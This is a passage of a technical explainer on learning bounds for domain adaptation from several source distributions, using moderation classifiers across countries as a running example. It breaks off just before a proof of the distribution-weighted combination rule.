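# Domain Adaptation from Multiple Source Distributions: Learning Bounds and Their Limits

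## The problem: several sources, one target

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies predictors trained on data from one population, the source, and used on another, the target. Often there are several sources. For instance, a firm may have thousands of rated reviews of films and books and want to classify travel reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but have almost no rated travel reviews to learn from. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) dates the first rigorous theory for a single source to 2007. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh), which the travel example comes from, addressed the case of several sources soon afterwards. In both cases, the aim is to bound the predictor's error on the target when target labels are scarce.

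Suppose a company runs a discussion site in three countries. It pays local raters in each country to label posts as acceptable or unacceptable, and it trains a classifier on their labels. The site then opens in a fourth country, where nobody has rated any posts. How often will the classifier's labels differ from those that raters there would give?

### Posts, verdicts and losses

Each post is an input x. Country i has an input distribution D_i, where D_i(x) is the share of post x among all posts written there. A separate labelling function f_i assigns each post its correct label in that country. If five people rate every post, f_i(x) can be the majority verdict. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) also allow fractional values, so 0.6 could stand for a post that 60% of raters reject. They call the pair of input distribution and labelling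 function a domain. If the correct labels are the same in every country, a single labelling function f replaces the f_i.

A predictor h (called a "hypothesis" in most papers) takes a post and returns a label or a score. The learner picks h from a predictor class H fixed in advance, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of a post's features with a threshold.

A loss L(h(x), f(x)) is the penalty for answering h(x) when the correct label is f(x). The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one. The expected loss of h on a population averages this penalty over all its posts:

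L(D, h, f) = Σ_x D(x) L(h(x), f(x))

Under 0-1 loss this is the error rate. The empirical loss L(S, h) is the same average over a sample S of m labelled posts. The company can compute the empirical loss, but it cares about the expected loss in the fourth country.

That country may resemble a blend of the other three. Its input distribution D_T is a mixture of theirs if, for every post x,

D_T(x) = λ_1 D_1(x) + λ_2 D_2(x) + λ_3 D_3(x)

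where the mixture weights λ_i are non-negative and sum to 1. Take weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a kind of post that makes up 10% of the traffic in the first country, 20% in the second and none in the third. It then makes up 11% of the target's traffic. No choice of weights can push that share above 20%, so calling the target a mixture is a real restriction. It also buys something. If all the countries share one labelling function, the expected loss of any single predictor on the mixture is the same weighted average of its losses on the sources. A predictor with at most 5% error in each of the three countries therefore has at most 5% error in the fourth. The trouble is that the company may well hold three predictors, each of them good only at home.

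### How easily a class fits noise

A low empirical loss is little evidence of a low expected loss if the class is so flexible that some predictor in it would fit the sample whatever the labels were. Learning theory has two standard measures of this flexibility.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of predictors is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, intervals on a line, which label points inside them plus and points outside minus, can produce all four labellings of two points. No interval can label three points in a row plus, minus, plus, so the VC dimension is 2. For rules that weigh n features and apply a threshold, it is n + 1. Mohri's lecture slides, *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, work through such cases and show that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of VC dimension, since sine waves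 with a single adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension. If a class can label a set of points in every way, some predictor in it fits even random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit on those points is no evidence of learning. Once m exceeds the VC dimension d, the class can produce at most (em/d)^d of the 2^m possible labellings of m points. As m grows, that becomes a tiny fraction, and a good fit starts to be evidence of learning.

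Rademacher complexity tests the same ability directly, on the inputs at hand. Take m posts, throw away the verdicts, and give each post a random sign σ_j, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Find the predictor in H that agrees best with the signs, and average the result over all the ways the coins could fall:

R_S(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ_j σ_j h(x_j) ]

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) For predictors that answer +1 or −1, the value is 1 if the class can match every pattern of signs and 0 if it contains a single predictor. A value of 0.2 means that, on average, the best predictor matches the coins on 60% of the posts. Averaging this value over samples of size m gives R_m(H). The factor in front varies between papers. Mohri and *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divide by m, whereas *Domain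 Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) and Redko and colleagues use 2/m. Combining a bound from one paper with a complexity computed from another's formula can therefore give a result that is off by a factor of two.

### The guarantee for one population

Suppose for now that the company trains and uses its classifier in the first country only. This is the ordinary case, and Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, put its condition plainly: the training data must be an unbiased sample of the distribution from which new cases will come. Let S consist of m posts drawn independently from D_1, with the raters' labels. Under 0-1 loss, Mohri derives the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every predictor in H at once:

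L(D_1, h, f_1) ≤ L(S, h) + √(2d log(em/d) / m) + √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

The logarithms are natural. The first square root accounts for choosing a hypothesis from a class, and is an upper bound on R_m(H). The second accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose the classifier weighs nine features of a post, so d = 10, and is trained on m = 10,000 posts, with δ = 0.05. The complexity term is then 0.126 and the confidence term is 0.012. If the classifier gets 8% of the training posts wrong, its error rate in the first country is at most 21.8%, with 95% confidence. With 100,000 posts and the same training error, the bound falls to 12.9%.

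These are cautious figures. A rule chosen before anyone saw the posts would need only the confidence term, about 1.2 points, so nearly all of the 13.8-point margin is there to allow for choosing the rule after seeing them. The margin also depends on the proof. The VC bound that Redko and colleagues quote gives 19 points for the same class and sample. Both are valid upper limits, and the actual gap may be much smaller than either.

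### The step that fails on another population

The proof uses the largest gap, over all predictors in H, between expected and empirical loss. Replacing one post in the sample changes this gap by at most 1/m. The confidence term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent draws, which keeps the gap close to its average.

To bound the average, we can introduce a second sample S′ of m posts from the same country. The expected loss of h equals its empirical loss on S′, averaged over draws of S′, so the gap becomes an average difference between losses on two samples. Since both samples come from D_1, swapping the j-th post of S with the j-th post of S′ doesn't change any probabilities. We can therefore flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the posts. These coin flips are the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity, and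 they give the complexity term in the bound.

Now let the target be the fourth country. The imagined sample S′ has to come from D_T while S still comes from D_1. A swap puts a post from one country into the other's sample, the probabilities change, and the coins have no justification any more. McDiarmid's inequality still applies, oddly enough. The largest gap stays close to its average, but nothing now forces that average to be small. One can see what is missing by splitting the gap in two:

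L(D_T, h, f_T) − L(S, h) = [L(D_T, h, f_T) − L(D_1, h, f_1)] + [L(D_1, h, f_1) − L(S, h)]

The right-hand bracket is the old gap, which shrinks as m grows. The left-hand bracket does not contain m at all.

A classifier's error rate can differ greatly between countries even when everybody agrees on how each post should be labeled. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of posts in standard language and 35% of posts in slang. If slang makes up 10% of posts in the first country and 60% in the fourth, the error rate is 8% in the first and 23% in the fourth. The fourth country's rate exceeds both the 21.8% limit computed from 10,000 posts and the 12.9% limit computed from 100,000, because the extra data came from the first country and tightened the limit only for that country.

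### Different posts, or different verdicts on the same post

In the slang example, only the mix of posts changed. This is called covariate shift, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines as the case in which the input distribution may differ but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Covariate shift is common in real traffic. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected posts from several English-speaking countries and found topics and words specific to each. South African posts, for example, mention the EFF, a political party whose name may not appear in the training data of a classifier trained elsewhere.

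Label disagreement is another matter. Suppose a sarcastic joke about a regional accent circulates in all four countries. Raters in the first three let it pass and raters in the fourth reject it. The input is identical and the correct label has changed, so f_T differs from f_1. Technical papers usually file this under concept shift. Both effects can occur together, and the troublesome left-hand bracket splits accordingly:

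L(D_T, h, f_T) − L(D_1, h, f_1) = [L(D_T, h, f_T) − L(D_T, h, f_1)] + [L(D_T, h, f_1) − L(D_1, h, f_1)]

The first bracket on the right measures how the loss changes when the judges change but the posts stay the same. Under 0-1 loss, it is at most the share of the target's posts on which the two countries' verdicts differ. The last bracket measures the effect of changing the posts with the same judges.

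The same literature uses a third term, prior probability shift, for a target where unacceptable posts are more or less common but look the same as before. When every post has one correct label, this is a special case of covariate shift, because each post keeps the same label.

Lee and colleagues had raters in five countries label the same 1,580 posts as hate or not, and took the majority verdict in each country. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain differed on 16.3%, and Singapore and South Africa on 26%. A classifier that reproduced the Singapore labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on 26% of these posts when judged against the South African labels, however much Singaporean data it was trained on. Some of this disagreement is chance, since a majority of five can change when different people rate, but pairs of countries agreed less on average than randomly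 composed groups of raters did. Raters within one country can also disagree. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared raters in the United States who belong to the group a post is about with raters who do not, and found that they disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Both datasets lean heavily towards contentious material, so the rate of disagreement over a site's everyday traffic is probably lower.

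Unrated posts from the fourth country will show the company that slang is more common there, but not that raters there object to the joke. Without some target labels, "only the inputs differ" is an assumption, and its plausibility depends on the task. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter passed on to a new user, and they say it should help if users generally agree on what spam is. Assuming such agreement seems reasonable for spam, but the figures above are evidence against it for offensive posts.

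### What the practitioner may hold

The theory differs depending on whether a learner has only a trained predictor from each source or has labelled source data. Mansour and colleagues illustrate the first case with speech recognition, where the recordings used to train a model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and may no longer exist when someone wants to combine several models. Their set-up also assumes an estimate of each source's input distribution, which can be made from unlabelled source inputs. With labelled source data, a learner can train a new model, but pooling the data takes computation and someone has to decide how much weight to give each source.

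When a few target labels are available, the learner faces a different trade-off, between a small sample from the target population and a large one from the source population. Ben-David and colleagues minimise α times the empirical target loss plus (1 − α) times the empirical source loss, and ask which α gives the best bound.

When there is no target data at all, the problem is called domain generalization. Wang and colleagues treat populations as random draws from a distribution over populations, just as posts are draws from D_1, so the company's sample size is three, however many posts it has rated. They must still limit how far a target can differ from a common reference, because the problem is infeasible without such a limit.

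The situations in the table can overlap: a company with labelled source data will often have unlabelled target posts as well.

| What the practitioner holds | The question it raises |
|---|---|
| Predictors only, one per source | How should they be combined so that the loss stays low on the target? |
| Labelled source data | How much should each source count when one predictor is trained on all of it? |
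| Unlabelled target inputs | How far is the target's input distribution from those of the sources? |
| A few target labels | How much should they count against the larger source data, and do they show that the target judges differently? |
| Nothing from the target | Which targets must one rule out before any guarantee is possible? |

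## Measuring how far the target is from a source

Labeling more posts in the first country does not change the gap between a classifier's error there and its error in the fourth country. To bound that gap, the company needs to measure how much the two countries differ, using only labeled posts from the first country and unlabeled posts from both. We can leave out the other two sources for now, since most of the difficulty is already present with one source and one target.

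### Why the L1 distance fails

The obvious candidate is the L1 distance, also known as variation distance. It looks for the set B of posts whose share of traffic differs most between the two countries:

d_1(D_1, D_T) = 2 max over all sets B of |D_1(B) − D_T(B)|

The distance d_1 ranges from 0 to 2. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, d_1, and the average difference between the two countries' labels. This bound is almost useless for two reasons.

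The first problem is that, for arbitrary distributions, no estimator can accurately estimate d_1 from a finite sample. Suppose the company draws 10,000 posts from each country and no text occurs in both samples. Let B be the set of posts drawn from the first country. B contains all of the first sample and none of the second, so the estimated distance is 2, the maximum. Two samples from the same country would also give 2 if they had no text in common.

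The L1 distance is also too strict, because it counts differences that don't affect the classifier's labels. Suppose every post in the fourth country ends with a local time stamp, which the classifier ignores. Stamped posts then make up all of the traffic there and none in the source country, so d_1 is again 2.

### The one-source bound

Both faults come from letting B be any set at all. An error is a disagreement between a predictor and the labelling function, so the sets that matter are those on which two labelling rules disagree. The company doesn't know f_T, but it does know its predictor class H. Write L(D, h, h′) for the share of posts in D to which h and h′ give different labels. The HΔH-divergence is

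d_HΔH(D_1, D_T) = 2 max over h, h′ in H of |L(D_1, h, h′) − L(D_T, h, h′)|

The Δ stands for symmetric difference, the set of posts that exactly one of the two predictors rejects. Predictors that ignore time stamps never disagree because of them, so differences in time stamps no longer add to the distance. If H has finite VC dimension, the value computed on samples converges to the true value, for the same reason that empirical losses converge to expected losses within a single population.

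One more quantity is necessary. Let h* be the predictor in H with the lowest sum of source error and target error, and call that sum the joint error J:

J = L(D_1, h*, f_1) + L(D_T, h*, f_T)

The proof needs only the triangle inequality: if h is wrong about a post, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree on it. Applied in the fourth country, this gives

L(D_T, h, f_T) ≤ L(D_T, h*, f_T) + L(D_T, h, h*)

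Now move the disagreement between h and h* from the fourth country to the first. By definition, half the divergence is the most that this move can cost:

L(D_T, h, h*) ≤ L(D_1, h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_1, D_T)

In the first country the triangle inequality applies again, because h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

L(D_1, h, h*) ≤ L(D_1, h, f_1) + L(D_1, h*, f_1)

Adding up, and collecting the two errors of h* into J, gives the one-source bound for every h in H:

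L(D_T, h, f_T) ≤ L(D_1, h, f_1) + ½ d_HΔH(D_1, D_T) + J

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) states the bound in both directions, so the target error also cannot fall below the source error by more than the same amount.

The slang example shows how loose the bound can be. The classifier's error rose from 8% to 23% because slang rose from 10% of posts to 60%. Suppose the posts are otherwise alike and some pair of predictors in H differs exactly on slang. Then half the divergence is 0.5, and the bound is 58% plus J, while the true error is 23%. The bound has to be this high because it holds for every predictor in H, including any that gets all standard posts right and all slang wrong, whose error would rise from 10% to 60%.

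### The joint error

The company can estimate the source error from raters' labels in the first country, and the divergence from unrated posts in both countries. It cannot estimate the joint error J from the data it holds, because J depends on f_T. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough target labels to estimate J accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treat J as negligible. This is reasonable because a single classifier that rewards favourable words and penalises unfavourable ones probably works for any product.

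For offensive posts it is much less reasonable. The Singapore and South African verdicts differed on 26% of Lee and colleagues' posts. Any predictor must contradict one country or the other on each of those posts, so J is at least 26% for that pair. The divergence is zero, because the inputs are identical.

J can also be large when the source and target share a labelling function, if no predictor in the class suits both populations. In an example from Mansour and colleagues, each input is a single number, and the correct label is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. Source inputs follow a normal distribution centred on −1 and target inputs one centred on +1, both with standard deviation 2. Each predictor has a single cut-off. The best one for the source outputs 1 above −1 and errs on 16% of the source and half of the target, with these error rates reversed for the best target predictor. The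 joint error is 66%.

A good fit on the source does not show that the class can fit the target. In ordinary learning, if a class cannot represent the labelling function, training error is high. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, who gave the first version of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, warn that this safeguard disappears in adaptation, because a labelling function can match some predictor on the source and be far from every predictor on the target. They think such cases are unlikely in realistic tasks if the class is rich enough. But while adding predictors to H can only lower J, it can also only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs of predictors that can disagree.

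### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

A maximum over all pairs of predictors sounds hard to compute. It turns out to be a classification problem. Take equal numbers of unrated posts from the two countries, label each post with its country of origin, and look for the classifier that best tells the countries apart. Then

divergence = 2 × (1 − share of source posts misplaced − share of target posts misplaced)

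The divergence is 0 if the best classifier can only guess, misplacing half of each sample, and 2 if it makes no mistakes. If it misplaces 35% of each sample, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, and half of that, 0.3, is added to the bound. A predictor with 8% error in the first country would then have an error of at most 38% plus J in the fourth, before any allowance for sampling.

The formula gives the HΔH-divergence only if the search covers every classifier of the form "h and h′ disagree". In practice people train an ordinary classifier from H, which may be too weak. Suppose the predictors use only a cut-off on length, the source has medium-length posts, and half of the target's posts are very short and half very long. The best single cut-off misclassifies half of the target and none of the source, which gives a divergence of 1. Two cut-offs that disagree on medium-length posts separate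 the source from the target perfectly, so the true value is 2. Training also rarely finds the best classifier. For linear rules, even approximating the lowest achievable error is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Both problems make the estimate too low, so the 0.3 in the example is only a lower bound on that term, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

As a rough gauge, the domain classifier is still useful. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* describes an experiment with a part-of-speech tagger (a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on) trained on financial news and used on biomedical abstracts. The tagger saw the words through three different sets of features:

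| Features | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen to link the two vocabularies | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With all the features, half the divergence is 0.9, so the bound on the error is at least 90%, while the tagger's actual error was 25.3%. The theory assumes two labels and the tagger chose among many, so it applies only loosely. Still, the feature set that did best on the target was the one with low training loss and low divergence. The random combinations obscured the difference between the two kinds of text, but also most of the information the tagger needed. On product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues likewise found that sources with a larger estimated divergence led to higher target error.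 I would trust an estimated divergence to rank the company's three countries by closeness to the fourth, but not to guarantee an error rate.

### The allowance for sampling

Even an exact maximum over the samples needs a margin for chance. For m′ unlabelled posts from each population and VC dimension d, the bound in Ben-David and colleagues (their Theorem 2) adds

4 √( (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ )

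With 100,000 posts from each country and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.20 for d = 10. For d = 1,601 it is 2.5, which makes the bound uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. A linear classifier that counts 1,600 words and word pairs, the kind the researchers used on the reviews, has this dimension. Reducing its margin to 0.1 would take about 98 million unlabelled posts from each country. The researchers had at most 6,000 reviews per product type, which gives a margin of about 9, and they say they had too little data for meaningful numbers.

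The lemma behind the theorem bounds the whole divergence with a factor of 4, so half the divergence needs only a factor of 2. The 2d inside the root assumes that the class of disagreement sets has at most twice the VC dimension of H, which the paper justifies with a remark about threshold networks. *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I* (2026) proves an upper bound of 9.09 times the VC dimension of H, which holds for every class. Using 2 instead of 4 outside the root and 9.09d instead of 2d inside it gives 0.21 and 2.7, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

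### Discrepancy: other losses

The divergence counts disagreements, which suits a classifier that accepts or rejects. If raters instead score each post for severity, it matters how far apart two predictions are. Mansour and colleagues replace the count by an arbitrary loss L and call the result the discrepancy:

disc(D_1, D_T) = max over h, h′ in H of |L(D_1, h, h′) − L(D_T, h, h′)|

Under 0-1 loss, discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence, so the domain classifier with 35% error gives a discrepancy of 0.3. Discrepancy is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different distributions. With one feature x, predictors of the form wx and squared loss, the expected loss between wx and w′x is (w − w′)² times the average of x², so only that average matters. A source where x is always 1 or −1 and a target where x is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise both have an average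 x² of 1, so their discrepancy is zero and they are interchangeable for this class and loss.

The estimation bound uses Rademacher complexity in place of VC dimension. For the loss |y − y′|^q with values up to M, and samples of m source and n target inputs, the true discrepancy exceeds the sample discrepancy by at most

4q (R_S(H) + R_T(H)) + 3M ( √(log(4/δ) / 2m) + √(log(4/δ) / 2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R_S and R_T are the complexities on the two samples, in the version with a factor of 2/m (or 2/n). Whether this improves on the VC margin depends on the class. If one simply plugs in the VC limit on the complexity for d = 10, the total is no better than before. But linear scores with weights and inputs of length at most 1 have a complexity of at most 2/√m, whatever the number of features. For absolute loss and 100,000 inputs a side, the margin is then about 0.11, even with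 1,600 features. The company gets this for a bound on scores, and turning scores into accept-or-reject labels brings the old problem back.

### A second form of the bound

Mansour and colleagues also rearrange the one-source bound. Let g_1 be the best predictor in H for the first country and g_T the best for the fourth. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, their Theorem 8 gives

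L(D_T, h, f_T) ≤ L(D_T, g_T, f_T) + L(D_1, h, g_1) + disc(D_1, D_T) + L(D_T, g_1, g_T)

The proof splits the disagreement between h and f_T in the fourth country into steps from h to g_1, from g_1 to g_T and from g_T to f_T. It then moves the step from h to g_1 to the first country, which adds one discrepancy. The printed theorem has its last term under D_1 instead of D_T, which doesn't match this proof. That version is also true, and can be proved by moving the disagreement between h and g_T to the first country before splitting it at g_1.

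They compare the two bounds in an extreme case, a class with one predictor and a single labelling function. The discrepancy is then zero, because there is no second predictor to disagree with the first. For the classifier with 8% error in the first country and 23% in the fourth, the older bound adds the 8% source error to the 31% joint error, giving 39%. Theorem 8 gives 23%, which is exact but trivially so, because with one predictor its bound is the target error itself. The comparison still shows a weakness of the older bound, which is three times the true error when the source and target errors are equal.

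Either bound can be the smaller one. Suppose g_1 makes no errors on the source and errs on 30% of the target, while g_T errs on 1% of the source and none of the target. The joint error is then 1%, while the last term of Theorem 8 is 30%. In the printed version, which measures that term under D_1, it is 1%. Training does not automatically make L(D_1, h, g_1) small, because two predictors that each err on 10% of the source can disagree on 20% of it. Every term that contains g_T depends on target labels, as J does.

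Squared loss violates the triangle inequality, so neither bound covers it directly. For kernel methods, a family that includes support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, Mansour and colleagues prove something different. They compare the predictor trained on source data with the one that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. On any single input, the losses of the two differ by at most

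κσ √( disc / ρ )

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, ρ is the strength of the penalty on complicated predictors, and κ and σ limit the size of the inputs and the steepness of the loss. In its simplest form the result requires f_T to belong to H and the two labelling functions to agree on the source sample. With κ = σ = ρ = 1, a discrepancy of 0.01 means a difference of at most 0.1. With ρ = 0.01 the limit is 1.

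### Reweighting the source to reduce discrepancy

If the bound depends on the discrepancy, the company can try to reduce the discrepancy by changing how much each source post counts in training, even though it cannot choose which posts are in the sample. Mansour and colleagues look for the weights that minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample.

The difficulty of reweighting a source sample to bring it closer to the target depends on the loss. Under 0-1 loss, it is a linear program with constraints for every disagreement set that the samples can distinguish. The upper bound on the number of these sets grows like the total number of points to the power 2d, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. For 2,000 points and d = 10, that is about 10^66. With squared loss and linear predictors, the weights must make the source's averages of products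 of features match the target's, and standard methods can find them in polynomial time. A problem with 16 features and several thousand points took about 15 seconds on a single processor in 2009.

When the classifier is a cut-off on a single feature, a simple method gives each labelled source point a weight equal to the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point on its right. In the example with normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, training without weights puts the cut-off at −1 and misclassifies half of the target. Training with these weights moves the cut-off to +1, the best place for a single cut-off, where the error is 16%.

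Reweighting has a hard limit. If 20% of the target's posts lie in a region that contains no source posts, and two predictors in the class differ exactly there, no choice of weights brings the discrepancy below 0.2. (Rényi divergence, a stricter measure, is infinite whenever the target has inputs that the source lacks, even if no two predictors disagree about them.)

Reweighting also changes the joint error, J, and this is the greater danger. Stavropoulos (2026) warns in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that reducing discrepancy by reweighting can raise J without limit. Suppose raters in the first and fourth countries agree on standard posts but give opposite verdicts on all slang, and H contains both labelling functions. With slang at 10% of the source and 60% of the target, the discrepancy is 50% and J is 10%. If the source is reweighted so that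 slang makes up 60%, the discrepancy falls to zero and J rises to 60%. A classifier that copies the first country's verdicts is wrong on 60% of the target before and after, but after reweighting the company can no longer see any sign of the problem.

Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, raise a different objection, that discrepancy minimisation is too cautious because it guards against pairs of predictors the learner would never consider. Their method lets the weights depend on the predictor being evaluated. They choose a set of plausible target labelling functions, compute the largest and smallest loss the predictor could have on the target if one of these were correct, and minimise the midpoint of the two plus a complexity penalty. This beat plain discrepancy minimisation in several of their experiments, but choosing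 the plausible set requires a judgement about f_T.

### What the 2025 and 2026 bounds add

A company usually wants to know only about the classifier it is about to deploy, so it doesn't need a maximum over all pairs of classifiers. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) follows a method that Rosenfeld and Garg introduced in 2023. The method keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second predictor, the critic, to agree with it on source posts and disagree with it on target posts. The critic's disagreement with the classifier on the target, minus its disagreement on the source, replaces the discrepancy. Because this difference involves no maximum over a whole class, the sampling margin has no VC dimension term. With 100,000 posts from each of the source and the target and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 20 or 250 for the older bound.

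This approach instead assumes that the critic is at least as unfavourable to the classifier as the true labels are. A badly trained critic breaks that assumption, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports that minimising the training losses in use does not necessarily produce the most unfavourable critic, even with unlimited data. Mishra and Liu worry about the opposite problem, critics that are too pessimistic. They stop rewarding disagreement on posts that could have come from either population, and get tighter limits that remain reliable on real datasets. To drop J, they assume that the same labelling function applies to both populations, which is false for the sarcastic joke about an accent.

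Stavropoulos keeps J and removes the source error instead. The idea is to ask more of the predictor than a low error. For every f in H, h should disagree with f on the target's posts no more often than f errs on the source's labels, give or take a small ε. Checking this takes no target labels. If it holds, it holds for h*, so h disagrees with h* on at most L(D_1, h*, f_1) + ε of the target. Adding the target error of h* gives a limit of J + ε. A learner can meet the same condition on source posts with existing algorithms from the study of fairness, where it goes by the name of multiaccuracy. Moving from source posts to target posts then costs a discrepancy computed for h alone:

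L(D_T, h, f_T) ≤ J + disc_h(D_1, D_T) + ε

If the two populations are identical and the best predictor is wrong on 10% of posts, J is 20%. The limit is then about 20%, whereas the older bound gives 30% for a predictor as good as the best one. This is an improvement, but the limit still depends on J, and the discrepancy can be intractable to compute even for simple classes of predictors.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, go after the unobservable term itself. They start from a difficulty with comparing f_1 and f_T directly: on posts that never occur in the first country, f_1 can be anything. So they match posts across the two populations, using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total distance (they add a small penalty that makes the pairing unique). The input shift S_X is the cost of this pairing,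 and the label shift S_Y is the average difference between the labels of matched posts. For a predictor whose output changes by at most A per unit of distance between inputs,

target loss ≤ source loss + A·B·S_X + C·S_Y

where B and C limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the label. The joke would be matched with itself at no distance, and the change of verdict would appear in S_Y.

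They tested the bound on data about the heat stability of enzymes, training on the largest enzyme family and predicting for 179 others. The errors mostly lay just below the estimated limits. However, their estimate of S_Y uses the labels of the target sample. A company can therefore use the bound to work out how much of its classifier's error comes from new kinds of posts and how much from different verdicts only if it has some rated posts from the fourth country. The bound also requires a predictor whose output changes gradually, so it again applies to scores and not to accept-or-reject labels.

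## Combining existing predictors when the target is a mixture of the sources

The bounds so far compare one source with one target, and they contain the joint error J, which nobody can compute without target labels. With several sources, J and the discrepancy both disappear if all the populations share one labelling function and the target is a mixture of the sources. Mansour and colleagues proved in 2008 that if each of k predictors has loss at most ε on its own source, some combination of them has loss barely above ε on every such target. The proof does not show how to find that combination, and the rules that anyone can compute have weaker guarantees.

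### What the learner is given

The learner receives input distributions D_1, …, D_k and predictors h_1, …, h_k, but no labels. A single labelling function f, unknown to the learner, applies everywhere, and L(D_i, h_i, f) ≤ ε for each i. The target's input distribution, D_λ, is a mixture of the D_i with weights λ_i, which the learner may or may not know. For the company, this means three classifiers, each with a loss of at most 5%, say, in its own country. (A later section drops the assumption that raters in all four countries share a labelling function.)

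The loss must be non-negative, symmetric, continuous and never larger than some number M. It must also be convex in the prediction, which means the loss of an average of predictions is no more than the average of their losses. The main example is absolute loss, |h(x) − f(x)|.

If 1 stands for "reject" and 0 for "accept", a combination of accept-or-reject classifiers may output a fraction, such as 0.7, for some post. If the company then rejects that post with probability 0.7, the absolute loss is the chance of a wrong verdict. If the company instead rejects every post that scores above 0.5, its error rate is at most twice the average absolute loss, because a verdict can be wrong only if the score is at least 0.5 away from the correct label.

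Someone may have a predictor without the labelled data used to train it because the data was lost, as with the speech recordings, or because privacy or licensing restrictions prevent its owner from sharing it. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) mentions hospitals that may not share labelled records but can share a predictor trained on them. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical and satellite images are often licensed for a single use, and that the owner of a commercial dataset may not allow anyone to pass it on with the model.

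In addition to its predictor, however, a hospital would have to release an estimate of D_i, which is a statistical model of its patients' records, or enough unlabelled records to build one. Privacy rules may forbid that too. Büyükbaş and colleagues work under a stricter condition that excludes any stored summary of the source data, which would make the rule described below unusable.

### Why a fixed average fails

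The natural way to combine predictors is to average them with fixed weights, h(x) = z_1 h_1(x) + … + z_k h_k(x). An example with two inputs, a and b, shows that this average can perform badly.

Suppose the first source contains only a, and the second contains only b. The correct label is 1 for a and 0 for b. The first source's predictor always outputs 1 and the second's always outputs 0, so each has zero loss on its own source. The target is half a and half b. A weighted average that gives weight z to the first predictor outputs z on both inputs. Its loss is 1 − z on a and z on b, so its average loss on the target is 1/2 for every z, the same as the expected loss from guessing labels by coin toss.

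The loss is 1/2 even for a learner who knows that the mixture is half and half, so the problem isn't caused by not knowing the target. It also arises with losses other than absolute loss. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) shows that the squared loss in this example is at least 1/4. The paper also treats cross-entropy, which is −log p when the predictor gives probability p to the correct label. With k sources, each containing one input with a label of its own, every fixed average has a cross-entropy loss of at least log k on some mixture, which is the same loss as guessing uniformly among the k labels.

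The example is extreme, because real predictors usually depend on their input. But any fixed average has the same defect to some degree, because it gives the first country's classifier as much influence on kinds of posts never seen in that country as on the posts it was trained on.

### The distribution-weighted rule

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. The distribution-weighted rule with combination weights z (non-negative and summing to 1) is

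h_z(x) = Σ_i [ z_i D_i(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x) ] h_i(x)

For an input x, the rule weights source i's predictor in proportion to z_i times the frequency of x in source i. For example, if the z_i are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a post has a frequency of 10% in the first country, 20% in the second and zero in the third, the products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0. The three classifiers then get weights of about 45%, 55% and 0% for this post. If all the sources have the same input distribution, the frequencies cancel and the rule becomes an average with fixed weights z_i.

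Suppose we choose a country at random with probabilities z_i, then a post at random from that country. By Bayes' rule, the bracket is the probability that the post came from country i, given its text. Cortes and colleagues use this in their 2020 paper to replace the frequencies D_i(x), which are hard to estimate, with the output of a classifier that predicts which country a post came from.

In the two-input example, the rule uses the first predictor on input a and the second on input b whenever both weights are positive, and its loss is zero.

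### When the mixture weights are known

Suppose the company knows λ, perhaps from unrated posts in the fourth country. It can then set z = λ, and the denominator in the rule becomes D_λ(x), the frequency of x in the target. Theorem 2 of Mansour and colleagues is that the loss of h_λ on this target is at most ε. The proof takes four lines:

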